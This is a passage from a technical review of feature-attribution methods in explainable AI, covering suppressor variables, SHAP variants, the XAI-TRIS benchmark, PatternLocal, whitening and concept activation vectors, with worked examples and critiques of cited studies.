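The suppressor's score is half of this. It is zero only if the noise terms are uncorrelated or $x_2$ equals the value predicted from $x_1$.

For example, let $s_1 = s_2 = c = 1$, so that both features contain the same noise $e$ and $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. The two inputs below both belong to class 1 and have an output of 1, but $e$ is 2 in one and −2 in the other.

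| Method | Input (3, 2) | Input (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, gradient times input | (3, −2) | (−1, 2) |
| Conditional SHAP | (0.998, 0.002) | (0.12, 0.88) |
| PatternAttribution | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

For the input $(3, 2)$, the first feature alone clearly indicates class 1, so conditional SHAP gives the suppressor almost no credit. For $(-1, -2)$, the first feature alone indicates the wrong class and the suppressor corrects the error, so it gets 88% of the credit.

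### Which methods credit the suppressor

The analysis covers about a dozen methods. SHAP, the raw gradient, LIME, integrated gradients, LRP and partial dependence plots (which show the average output at each value of a feature) all give the suppressor a nonzero score. The printed formula for integrated gradients contains squared feature values, which cannot be right for a linear model. The score should be $-k(x_2 - x'_2)$, where $x'_2$ is the value of $x_2$ at the reference point. This is still nonzero unless $x_2$ equals $x'_2$.

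A counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to an input that reverses a decision, also involves the suppressor. In the example, the point on the decision boundary nearest to $(3, 2)$ is $(2.5, 2.5)$, so the smallest change lowers the first feature by 0.5 and raises the suppressor by 0.5.

The covariance pattern gives the suppressor exactly zero, since

$$\mathrm{cov}[x_2, f(x)] = c\, s_1 s_2 - k s_2^2 = 0.$$

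PatternNet and PatternAttribution therefore also give $x_2$ zero. FIRM does so because it depends on the expected output given $x_2$ alone, which the derivation showed to be $v(\{2\}) = 0$.

Shapley values can also divide $R^2$, the proportion of the target's variance that a model explains, among the features. Wilming and colleagues found that the suppressor gets zero if every $R^2$ is calculated with the full model's weights, but not if a separate model is fitted to each subset of features. In the example, separate least-squares models have an $R^2$ of 0.5 with the first feature alone, 0 with the suppressor alone and 1 with both, so the Shapley values are 0.75 for the first feature and 0.25 for the suppressor.

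Deletion tests also make the suppressor appear important. In the two-number example, setting the suppressor to zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, and shuffling its values among the inputs raises the error to 2. Wilming and colleagues conclude that deletion tests cannot replace a test of correctness. Their conclusion assumes that correct maps leave suppressors out.

They acknowledge that real suppressors are rarely perfectly independent of the target. If $x_2$ contained a little of the signal, its correct score would no longer be zero, but it is unclear what the score should be.

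### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Suppressors can also occur in photographs. If a translucent watermark covers part of an animal and part of the background, a network can use the watermarked background to work out how to remove the watermark's effect from the pixels showing the animal. The watermark may be a suppressor even if it appears equally often on every class, but if it appears more often on one class, it is informative about the class and the network can use it as a shortcut.

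In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether saliency maps reflect this difference. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs, with the watermark always in the same place. They trained convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested each network on all three versions. The last three columns show the AUROC for telling cats from dogs.

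| Training images | Dogs with watermark | Cats with watermark | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 80% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded images had learned the shortcut, since they did much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the class. The balanced networks did equally well on all three versions.

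Clark and colleagues then made maps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark, using DeConvNet, integrated gradients, a gradient version of SHAP and two variants of LRP. They divided the average absolute score inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, for networks from all three settings. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced images explained only 2% to 3%.

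All five methods gave the watermark the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. If suppression were the main cause, the watermark should have been highlighted more in networks trained on balanced images, because only those networks could have learned to use it for cancelling. Clark and colleagues therefore attribute most of the effect to salience, meaning the watermark's brightness and sharp edges. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter that does not use the network.

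Novelty may also contribute. When Clark and colleagues included the networks trained without watermarks, the training setting explained 8% to 31% of the variance. They reject novelty as the main cause because networks that had seen many watermarks also highlighted them.

They repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 0 stood for the brightest colour and 1 for the darkest. The images looked the same and the networks classified them about as well. But the gradient version of SHAP and one variant of LRP gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three training settings. DeConvNet and the other LRP variant still gave the area more importance.

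The constant-shift argument helps explain this reversal. Methods that multiply by the pixel value, or by its distance from a zero reference point, give bright pixels a large factor when white is coded as 1 and a small one when it is coded as 0. Both problems from 2017 therefore affect this experiment, and the pixel coding seems to matter more than the suppressor.

A second experiment changed the brightness of entire photographs of animals and vehicles. Every method except DeConvNet assigned more importance to the lightness channel for brighter test images and less for darker ones, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training.

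The study is limited for the present question because it did not include PatternNet or PatternAttribution and because it took absolute values, which removes the sign of the evidence. In a network with the shortcut, the watermark should count towards "dog", which a signed map might show but an unsigned map can't.

### True to the model or true to the data

Whether the benchmarks measure errors at all depends on what "important" means. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if a nonzero score for a feature always indicates that the feature is statistically associated with the target:

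$$\text{feature } j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y,$$

where $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". They call the property necessary but not sufficient for the purposes people usually have in mind, which include finding faults in models, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to change. Their argument is that people who see a highlighted feature assume that it is related to the target. With a suppressor, this assumption is false.

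The opposing view is that the classifier $x_1 - x_2$ does use $x_2$, so an explanation that gives $x_2$ zero attribution misdescribes the classifier. Hugh Chen and colleagues put the choice in the title of a 2020 paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* That year, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* for the marginal version of SHAP over the conditional one.

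Methods that use correlations between features can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a poor model of the same data uses only the first feature, $f(x) = x_1$, and the input is $(-1, -2)$. Conditional SHAP needs the expected output given $x_2 = -2$, which is −2, because $x_2$ reveals the noise in $x_1$. The resulting scores are $(0, -1)$, which give all the credit to the unused feature. Marginal SHAP gives $(-1, 0)$. The covariance pattern has a milder form of this fault, since its entry for the unused heartbeat channel was nonzero.

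Haufe and colleagues reply that "using a feature" is unclear. In their simplest example, $x_1 = y - x_2$, and the best model adds the two features, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 = y$. Both weights are 1, but the output is statistically independent of $x_2$. Suppose $x_2$ is a protected attribute such as sex in a hiring model. The weight on $x_2$ looks like discrimination, but it removes sex from the prediction.

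The two sides are considering different changes. If the lighting in the two-number example becomes brighter, both inputs rise together and the output stays the same. If someone edits only the second input, the output changes. Marginal SHAP and the gradient describe the effect of such edits, while the association property concerns how features and target vary together in the world. Both descriptions are correct, and we can't use the example to choose between them.

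The watermark results are a problem both for the claim that the maps reflect the model and for the claim that they reflect the data. The balanced networks classified equally well with and without watermarks, and the maps of networks with and without the shortcut hardly differed. If the maps reflected the model, they should have differed clearly between those networks. If they reflected the data, they should have shown whether the watermark predicted the class.

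### When single features carry no information

The association property is defined one feature at a time, which causes a problem when features matter only in combination. In the standard example, exclusive-or, $y$ is 1 if two fair coins match and −1 if they differ. Each coin is independent of $y$, because the other is equally likely to match it or differ, whatever it shows. A method with the association property must therefore assign zero importance to both coins, even though together they determine $y$ completely.

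Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, make this point with the product $y = x_1 x_2$. The paper gives the coins values of 0 and 1, but the example doesn't work with those values. The average of $y$ is 1/4, and knowing one coin changes it to 1/2 or 0, so each coin has some importance of its own. If the values are 1 and −1 instead, the product is exclusive-or in the form above, and the paper's conclusion is correct.

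Measuring features in combination brings back the suppressor problem, however. Their main example is a blood glucose test for diabetes on a patient who has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\, C + 40\, Y + U.$$

$G$ is the glucose reading, $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. The probability of diabetes is 15%, and $C$ has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Breakfast carbohydrate and diabetes are independent, but both raise glucose, so glucose is what causal inference calls a collider, a common effect of two causes.

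Suppose the reading is 140. Without knowing about breakfast, the probability of diabetes is 61%. If the patient ate a lot ($C = 100$), it drops to 2%, because breakfast accounts for the high reading. The ordinary Shapley value of breakfast averages its effect without and with knowledge of the glucose reading:

$$\phi(C) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.15 - 0.15) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.02 - 0.61) \approx -0.30.$$

A reader could take this to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

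In causal context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley, the other features form a context that one sets by intervention instead of observing. The importance of feature $j$ in the context of a set $S$ is

$$I_{\mathrm{do}(S)}(x_j) = E[y \mid x_j, \mathrm{do}(S)] - E[y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)],$$

where $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means fixing the features in $S$ from outside, which cuts them off from their usual causes. The final score is the usual Shapley average of these values over all sets $S$. If a drip held the patient's glucose at 140 whatever they had eaten, the size of the breakfast would reveal nothing about diabetes. So $I_{\mathrm{do}(G)}(C) = 0$, and breakfast gets a score of zero.

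The score of glucose stays at about 0.17 and still takes breakfast into account. Glucose still responds as usual to breakfast and diabetes when breakfast is set by intervention, so knowing the breakfast still makes the glucose reading easier to interpret, and glucose gets the credit for this.

For exclusive-or, cc-Shapley gives each coin a score of $\tfrac{1}{2} x_1 x_2$, because the coins cause $y$ and fixing one leaves the other's effect intact. This departs from the association property, which neither coin satisfies. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley gives zero to any feature that is separated from the target in this graph. Such separation and statistical independence usually go together, but in exclusive-or each coin is independent of the target and still connected to it.

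cc-Shapley gives up completeness. In the breakfast case, the probability of diabetes fell from 15% to 2%, a change of −0.13. The ordinary Shapley values, −0.30 and 0.17, add up to this. The cc-Shapley values are 0 and 0.17, so their sum is positive although the prediction went down. They describe how features relate to the disease, and they are a poor account of why this patient's predicted risk was low. They also explain the target instead of any particular trained model.

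The problem also affects relevant features. In a larger simulated example, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values gave body mass index a negative score because glucose and long-term blood sugar are effects of both body mass index and diabetes. cc-Shapley gave it a positive score. Martin and Haufe also applied the method to real measurements of eight proteins whose causal graph was known. One protein, PKC, had a slightly positive association with the target, which cc-Shapley preserved, while its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative.

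The method's main requirement is a known causal graph, which usually takes expert knowledge to build. It also assumes that no hidden variable influences several of the measured ones. It fits two models for every pairing of a feature with a set of other features, and the number of sets doubles with each additional feature. It does not currently suit images, because a given pixel has no fixed meaning across photographs.

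Most other causal versions of Shapley values don't suit a target that causes its features, as a disease causes symptoms. One of them, do-Shapley, gives glucose a score of zero in the breakfast example, because changing someone's glucose reading does not give them diabetes.

### Debugging, discovery and recourse

A developer who is debugging a model and wants to remove unused inputs needs a list of the features the model uses. That list should include suppressors, because deleting one would make the predictions worse even though it has no association with the target. Haufe and colleagues grant that developers may want such a list and that most attribution methods aim to provide it.

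When a regulator finds a protected attribute in a hiring model, the list shows only that the attribute enters the calculation. To tell whether the model exploits the attribute or cancels it, the regulator also needs to know how the attribute relates to job performance and to the other features. The same is true of a watermark that might be a shortcut or a suppressor.

The association standard suits scientific discovery better. If a method highlights a suppressor gene, researchers may look for a link to the disease that isn't there. But Haufe and colleagues also describe the hope that explanations will reveal complex interactions between genes, and a pure exclusive-or interaction would fail their criterion. Discovery therefore needs a standard that covers combinations of features. In the breakfast example, observed data without causal knowledge also gave a misleading answer.

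Recourse is advice on what to change to get a better outcome. A rejected loan applicant who only wants approval needs an explanation that accurately describes how the model works, and changing a suppressor may be good advice. But changing it won't help an applicant who wants to become less likely to default.

Association isn't enough for that purpose either. A symptom is associated with its disease, so it passes the criterion, but treating the symptom need not affect the disease. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues showing that recourse in general requires complete knowledge of the causal model behind the data, which is rarely available. Karimi and colleagues also developed methods for cases where that knowledge is partial.

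## PatternLocal and whitening: removing the distractor for non-linear models

The covariance formula removes suppressors from the explanation of a linear model. It can fail when the class depends on a combination of pixels, because each pixel's covariance with the class can then be zero. PatternLocal and whitening extend the idea to non-linear models. PatternLocal applies the formula separately around each input, and whitening removes the correlations between features before training. Researchers tested both on the XAI-TRIS benchmark.

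### The XAI-TRIS benchmark

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the suppressor tests to non-linear tasks. Their images, 8 by 8 or 64 by 64 pixels, contain tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. There are four tasks with two classes each:

| Task | What separates the classes |
|---|---|
| LIN | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
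| MULT | The same shapes and positions, but the shape shrinks the noise beneath it towards zero |
| RIGID | A T or an L in any position and any of four rotations |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, each either added or subtracted; the class depends on whether their signs match |

In three of the tasks, an image is a weighted sum of the shape $a$ and the noise $\eta$, $x = \alpha a + (1 - \alpha)\eta$, so a larger $\alpha$ makes the shape easier to see. The two main kinds of noise are WHITE, which is independent at every pixel, and CORR, which is blurred so that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. With CORR noise, a model can use pixels just outside the tetromino, called suppressors, to estimate some of the noise inside it and subtract that noise.

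The correct answer is the pixels the tetromino covers. In LIN and MULT, both possible positions count as correct in every image, because a missing T is as informative as a present L.

XOR conflicts with the association property for the same reason as the earlier two-coin example. No tetromino pixel is informative about the class on its own, but the benchmark counts all of them as correct.

Three scores compare a map with the answer, all using absolute values:

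- Precision takes as many top-ranked pixels as there are correct ones and gives the proportion that are correct.
- Earth mover's distance (EMD) is the cost of moving the map's importance onto the correct pixels, divided by the largest distance in the image. If all the importance in an 8 by 8 image has to move by one pixel, the EMD is about 0.10.
- Importance mass error (IME) is the proportion of importance outside the correct pixels.

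A model may rely on only one of a tetromino's four squares. A map that marks just that square has an IME of 0, but its EMD is above 0 because matching the whole tetromino requires moving some of the importance to the other three squares.

Attribution methods did not mark the tetrominoes consistently, and edge-detection filters, which ignore the model, sometimes did better. PatternNet and PatternAttribution also had weaknesses on the non-linear tasks.

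### A pattern for each input

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced PatternLocal, which explains one input $x_\star$ in two steps.

The first step approximates the model near $x_\star$ by a linear function with weights $w$. The weights can come from LIME, which tests altered copies of the input, or from gradients or a version of SHAP. These weights are a local filter, so they may include suppressors.

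The second step goes back to the training data. It calculates the linear function's output, $\tilde{y} = w^T x$, for each training example and regresses the features on that output. Examples near $x_\star$ count for more, according to a kernel $\Pi$ that decreases with distance:

$$a = \arg\min_u \; E\big[\Pi(x)\, \|x - u\tilde{y}\|^2\big] + \lambda \|u\|^2.$$

If the local averages of $x$ and $\tilde{y}$ are subtracted first, the solution is

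$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_\Pi[x, \tilde{y}]}{\mathrm{var}_\Pi[\tilde{y}] + \lambda},$$

which is the brain-imaging formula with a weighted covariance and an extra constant. The features $x$ can be raw pixels, patches of similar pixels called superpixels, or a compressed version of the image.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with an XOR problem that has a suppressor:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d.$$

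The class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, and the hidden variables $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ are independent and normal. The exact decision function is $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, and its gradient is $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$. At $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$, the gradient is $(-1, 2, 3)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ has the largest weight. The output of the local linear function varies as $-s_1 + 2s_2$, which doesn't depend on $d$, so its covariance with $x_3$ over the whole dataset is zero. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ have variance 1, the pattern is proportional to $(-1, 2, 0)$.

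### Neighbourhood and regularisation

Gjølbye and colleagues state this result for any kernel that depends only on distance, but their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. A narrow kernel changes those covariances. The two-number example, $x = (y + e,\; e)$ with the filter $(1, -1)$, makes the effect easy to calculate. If $y$ and $e$ are normal with variance 1 and the kernel is a normal curve with standard deviation $h$, the inverse of the local covariance matrix is $\Sigma^{-1} + I/h^2$, and the pattern becomes

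$$a \propto \Big(1,\; -\frac{1}{1 + h^2}\Big).$$

| Width of the neighbourhood, $h$ | Pattern, with first entry set to 1 |
|---|---|
| Whole dataset | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, −0.10) |
| 1 | (1, −0.50) |
| 0.3 | (1, −0.92) |

The width of the neighbourhood determines how much of the distractor stays in PatternLocal's map. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the kernel makes the data look equally spread in every direction, so PatternLocal returns the filter it started with. A very wide neighbourhood removes the suppressor but ignores differences between regions of the data, which are the reason for using a local method.

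In the formula above, the regularisation setting $\lambda$ divides every entry of the pattern by the same number, so it changes the size of the map but not its shape. EMD and IME don't depend on size, so $\lambda$ can't affect either score. Gjølbye and colleagues also tried a penalty on absolute values, which can change the map's shape by setting small entries to zero.

### Scores on tetrominoes

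Gjølbye and colleagues used 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each version of LIN, RIGID and XOR. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks to at least 90% accuracy and compared PatternLocal with LIME, the raw gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, a gradient version of SHAP, Guided Backprop and two edge filters. With the fully connected network, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on XOR and RIGID, except on RIGID with correlated noise, where the edge filters did as well or better. The filters have an advantage there because tetrominoes have sharp outlines.

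The most direct evidence about suppressors comes from an XOR experiment that kept the shapes equally visible while gradually replacing independent noise with correlated noise. Every method's scores worsened except PatternLocal's, which remained stable.

However, removing suppressors cannot fully explain PatternLocal's lead, because in the example maps its advantage was most marked with independent noise, where there are no suppressors to remove. The covariance matrix probably helps in another way. Suppose two pixels belong to a tetromino and share a value of 1 or −1, a third belongs to the background, and each has independent noise with variance 0.25. If the local weights are $(1, 0, 1)$, multiplying them by the covariance matrix gives $(1.25, 1, 0.25)$. The background pixel's value falls from 1 to 0.25, and the second tetromino pixel's value rises from 0 to 1.

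The covariance matrix improves PatternLocal's score, but it is computed from the data. A tetromino that appears in the same place in every image dominates this matrix, so even poor weights could produce a map that resembles the tetromino. Running PatternLocal with random weights would show how much of its score depends on the model.

The tuning also favoured PatternLocal, which had several parameters to tune, including two neighbourhood widths, while LIME had one and the raw gradient had none. For every combination of task, noise and visibility, an automatic search tried 200 settings and kept those whose maps had the lowest EMD from the correct answers on validation images. With real photographs, a user would have to choose the widths by some other criterion.

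### Scores on brain scans

The second benchmark has 7,500 brain-scan slices with artificial lesions, a third of them for training. A convolutional network has to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. Gjølbye and colleagues scored the complete maps and then only the parts with importance above 0.9. Lower values are better:

| Method | EMD, whole map | IME, whole map | EMD, above 0.9 | IME, above 0.9 |
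|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Raw gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

On whole maps, PatternLocal did slightly better than LIME and worse than all the gradient methods and both edge filters. It placed about 97% of its importance outside the lesions. Above the threshold, PatternLocal had the best EMD, but integrated gradients placed much more of its importance inside the lesions, though this varied widely between images. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

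Gjølbye and colleagues argue that the threshold is more realistic because people look mainly at the strongest regions, and that PatternLocal and LIME used superpixels here, which cannot follow a lesion's outline exactly. Both points are reasonable, but the result then depends on the choice of threshold. They later added a test on EEG recordings of imagined movements and described the explanations as physiologically plausible, which is the only check available, as it was for the original EEG patterns.

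### PatternLocal and PatternAttribution

PatternLocal estimates one pattern for the whole model and must estimate a new one for each image, whereas PatternAttribution estimates patterns for every neuron once and reuses them. PatternLocal doesn't need the network's internal weights if LIME supplies the linear function. Its result also doesn't depend on how the network divides the calculation into layers. PatternNet returned a spurious score for the second input when the two-number model had two layers, but PatternLocal, with a wide neighbourhood, gives $(1, 0)$ for both versions. PatternLocal also has no chain of layer matrices that could converge to a single direction.

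PatternLocal depends on the quality of one linear approximation. Amoukou and Brunel (2025) found in *Regional Explanations* that LIME can fail to detect locally important features even when the features are independent and the calculations are exact. PatternLocal's second step cannot correct such an error when the features are independent and have equal variance in the neighbourhood, because the pattern is then proportional to the weights.

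The two methods' maps also represent different quantities. PatternLocal returns the pattern itself, which makes it closer to PatternNet. The counterpart of PatternAttribution would be the product $w \odot a$, whose entries sum to 1 when $\lambda$ is zero. Gjølbye and colleagues tested neither of the 2017 pattern methods, so a direct comparison is missing.

The PatternLocal paper acknowledges that the method needs representative training data near each input, which may be scarce or private. The method also assumes that the same pixel has a similar meaning across images. This is realistic for medical scans taken from a standard angle, but not for ordinary photographs, where a cat can be anywhere. The paper advises treating the maps as suggestive, since the method can still give importance to the wrong features.

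Additive models, which sum one curve per feature, may not need a local approximation. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) generalised the pattern formula directly to these models in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*.

### Whitening the two-number example

Suppressors depend on correlations between features, so one approach is to remove the correlations before training. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) transformed the data, trained models on the result and then explained those models.

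Whitening multiplies the features by a matrix $W$ so that the new features, $z = Wx$, are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Many matrices do this, because rotating whitened data leaves it white. Clark and colleagues chose transforms that keep one new feature for each pixel, so that they could still draw the map as an image:

- Sphering uses $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix.
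- Symmetric orthogonalisation uses the matrix of average products of features, which equals the covariance matrix if the data have an average of zero.
- Optimal signal preservation uses the correlation matrix.
- Cholesky whitening leaves the first feature alone apart from its scale, removes the first from the second, removes both from the third, and so on.
- Partial regression predicts each feature from all the others and keeps the error. The errors can still be correlated, so this is not strictly whitening.

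Let $y$ and $e$ have variance 1 in the two-number example. The table gives the new features and the weights that recover $y$ from them:

| Transform | New first feature | New second feature | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $y + e$ | $e$ | (1, −1) |
| Sphering | $(2y + e)/\sqrt{5}$ | $(2e - y)/\sqrt{5}$ | (0.89, −0.45) |
| Cholesky, first input first | $(y + e)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(e - y)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0.71, −0.71) |
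| Cholesky, second input first | $y$ | $e$ | (1, 0) |
| Partial regression | $y$ | $(e - y)/2$ | (1, 0) |

Sphering halves the suppressor's relative weight. In general, if $a$ is the signal direction, the best linear filter is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}a$. After sphering, it is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}a$, which is halfway between the original filter and the pattern $a$.

Clark and colleagues conclude that only partial regression removes the suppressor's weight in a two-feature problem, but Cholesky whitening also removes it when the features are put in reverse order. With the suppressor first, subtracting it from the other input leaves exactly $y$, so the suppressor's weight must be zero. They report a nonzero weight for this order, but reordering the covariance matrix without reordering the class means produces the weights they printed.

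They also write that partial regression will not work with more features. For the best linear classifier, the algebra gives a different answer. Let $\Omega = \Sigma^{-1}$. The error left after predicting feature $i$ from the others is $r_i = (\Omega x)_i / \Omega_{ii}$, and the classifier is

$$a^T \Omega x = \sum_i a_i\, \Omega_{ii}\, r_i.$$

Each new feature's weight is its entry in the pattern times a positive number. So if $\Sigma$ is invertible, a feature without signal gets zero weight, however many features there are.

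None of these transforms makes the model independent of the suppressor. With partial regression, the new first feature is $x_1 - x_2$, so the preprocessing does the subtraction that the model did before. Differentiating the transform and model together with respect to the original inputs gives the gradient $(1, -1)$ again.

The new features may also not correspond to the original pixels at the same positions. After sphering, the second feature contains $-y$, so it is informative about the class and its nonzero weight is correct by the association standard. But the weight is misleading when drawn at the position of the original second pixel, which contained only the distractor.

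### Which transforms helped

Clark and colleagues tested the five transforms on all four XAI-TRIS tasks, using 8-by-8-pixel images. They used a logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, each with at least 80% accuracy, and applied 16 explanation methods, including PatternNet and PatternAttribution.

Correlated noise lowered the average scores. Sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation raised them the most, almost to the level for images with independent noise. Cholesky whitening and partial regression sometimes helped, but less. In the example maps, importance became more concentrated on the tetrominoes for integrated gradients and the gradient version of SHAP.

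The gains were not consistent across explanation methods. Clark and colleagues plot the scores as distributions without giving numerical averages, and they describe the improvement in EMD from symmetric orthogonalisation as slight. If a slight improvement brought the scores nearly back to their level under independent noise, the correlated noise had not lowered them much.

Partial regression removes the suppressor in the linear case, but it did worst in practice. Three of the four tasks are non-linear, and the transforms only address linear relationships. Blurred noise may add to the difficulty, because a pixel's neighbours predict it almost perfectly. Partial regression then keeps only a tiny prediction error, which is sensitive to small mistakes in the estimated covariances. Cholesky whitening may have done poorly because of the order of the pixels. Clark and colleagues tried only one order,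 row by row from the top left.

### What the remedies need

Unlike a plain gradient, which needs only a network and an input, PatternLocal and whitening also need data in which the signal and distractor vary as they do in the cases being explained. If a hospital replaces its scanner and the noise in neighbouring pixels becomes less correlated, a correction based on the old covariances will remove the wrong amount of the distractor.

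Both methods also require choices that the data do not determine. A PatternLocal user must choose a neighbourhood, a way of simplifying the image and, with LIME, a replacement value for missing features. That last choice brings back the dispute over reference points. A whitening user must choose a transform. The whitening experiments also required training a new model, so their results do not explain a network already in use.

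No outside group seems to have published a test of PatternLocal or whitening. Stefan Haufe co-authored XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal and the whitening study. This doesn't invalidate the results, but the benchmark and both remedies are based on the same view of what a correct explanation is. In a useful outside test, researchers would choose the neighbourhood or transform without access to the correct answers. They should also include photographs, where Clark and colleagues found that a watermark's visual prominence affected the maps far more than its statistical role did, a problem that removing suppressors would not correct.

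## Concept directions in hidden layers: weight vector or pattern

No single pixel represents a concept such as a band-aid, so researchers who want to know whether a skin-cancer classifier reacts to band-aids look for the concept in a hidden layer. There, each image produces a list of activations, one number per neuron. The researchers train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with band-aids from those of images without them, and take its weight vector as the direction of the concept. Been Kim, who co-authored the PatternNet paper, introduced these directions with other colleagues in 2018 under the name concept activation vectors.

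The classifier's weights are a filter. They show how to detect the band-aid, but not necessarily how the activations change when one appears.

### A concept in two neurons

The two-number example also applies to a hidden layer if a band-aid raises the first of two neurons' activations by 1 and a change in lighting changes both by the same amount.

| | Bright light | Dim light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
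| With band-aid | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Without band-aid | (2, 2) | (−2, −2) | (0, 0) |

The filter $(1, -1)$ gives 1 for images with a band-aid and 0 for images without one, but adding a band-aid moves the activations along $(1, 0)$.

The difference matters in TCAV, the test for which Kim and colleagues introduced these vectors. TCAV multiplies the gradient of a class score with respect to the activations by the concept vector $h$:

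$$\text{sensitivity} = \nabla_a f \cdot h.$$

The TCAV score is the proportion of concept images with a positive sensitivity, and a score near 0.5 counts as no influence. If the gradient is $(1, 2)$, a band-aid raises the class score by 1. But with the filter as the concept vector, the sensitivity is $1 - 2 = -1$, so band-aids appear to lower the score. If the gradient is $(0, 1)$, band-aids have no effect, but the sensitivity computed with the filter is still $-1$.

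### The pattern as a difference of averages

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed using the pattern as the concept vector instead. They cite both Haufe and colleagues and the PatternNet paper, and they modelled their toy experiment on the latter. They use the covariance formula, with the concept label $t$ in place of the model's output. For a yes/no label, it reduces to a simple quantity. Let $t$ be 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the rest, let $p$ be the proportion with the concept, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average activations of the two groups. Then $E[xt] = p\mu_1$ and $E[x] = p\mu_1 + (1-p)\mu_0$, so

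$$\mathrm{cov}[x, t] = p\mu_1 - p\big(p\mu_1 + (1-p)\mu_0\big) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

The variance of $t$ is $p(1-p)$, and therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, t]}{\mathrm{var}(t)} = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

The preprint version (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) contains the same derivation. With labels of −1 and 1, the formula gives half this vector, which points the same way. In the band-aid example, it gives $(1, 0)$. Computing the vector requires two averages and a subtraction, with no classifier to train or regularisation strength to choose.

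Rescaling a neuron's activations changes the pattern and the weight vector in opposite ways. If the activations become 1,000 times larger, the neuron's entry in the pattern also becomes 1,000 times larger, but its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression becomes 1,000 times smaller. The pattern therefore still points in the direction the concept moves the activations, while the weight vector generally does not.

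A concept vector computed as a pattern also includes any distractor that correlates with the concept. For instance, if most of the photographs with band-aids came from a clinic with bright lamps, the vector would also include the bright lighting.

### Experiments with a known direction

Pahde and colleagues built three image datasets in which they controlled the concept, so they could check concept vectors against a known answer. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone-age dataset. The third dataset contains artificial birds in ten classes. Each class has one defining part, such as a beak or a wing, and the other parts vary at random.

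They then compared each image's activations with and without the concept. The difference is the true direction for that image. They measured the quality of a concept vector by its average cosine similarity with these directions.

The pattern matched the true directions better than the weights of a support vector machine, the usual choice of classifier, in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets. The weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations before training brought the weights closer to the true directions, but the pattern was still closer.

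The measure favours the pattern because both the pattern and the true directions are differences between activations with and without the concept. If the concept appears at random, the difference between the group averages estimates the average paired difference. The result confirms that this estimate works on real activations, but applications are a more independent test.

In one application, Pahde and colleagues used TCAV on the artificial birds, where the network has to use the part that defines each class. They measured the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5. The pattern reached the maximum distance, 0.5, on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, while the classifier weights reached it only on ResNet-18. This measure ignores the sign, so a vector that wrongly gave a negative sensitivity for every image would also reach the maximum. Their heat maps are somewhat reassuring, because the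 pattern's positive sensitivity was concentrated on the correct parts of the birds.

### Correcting a model that relies on a shortcut

A concept vector can also help to remove a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned each network with an additional penalty on its sensitivity to the unwanted concept:

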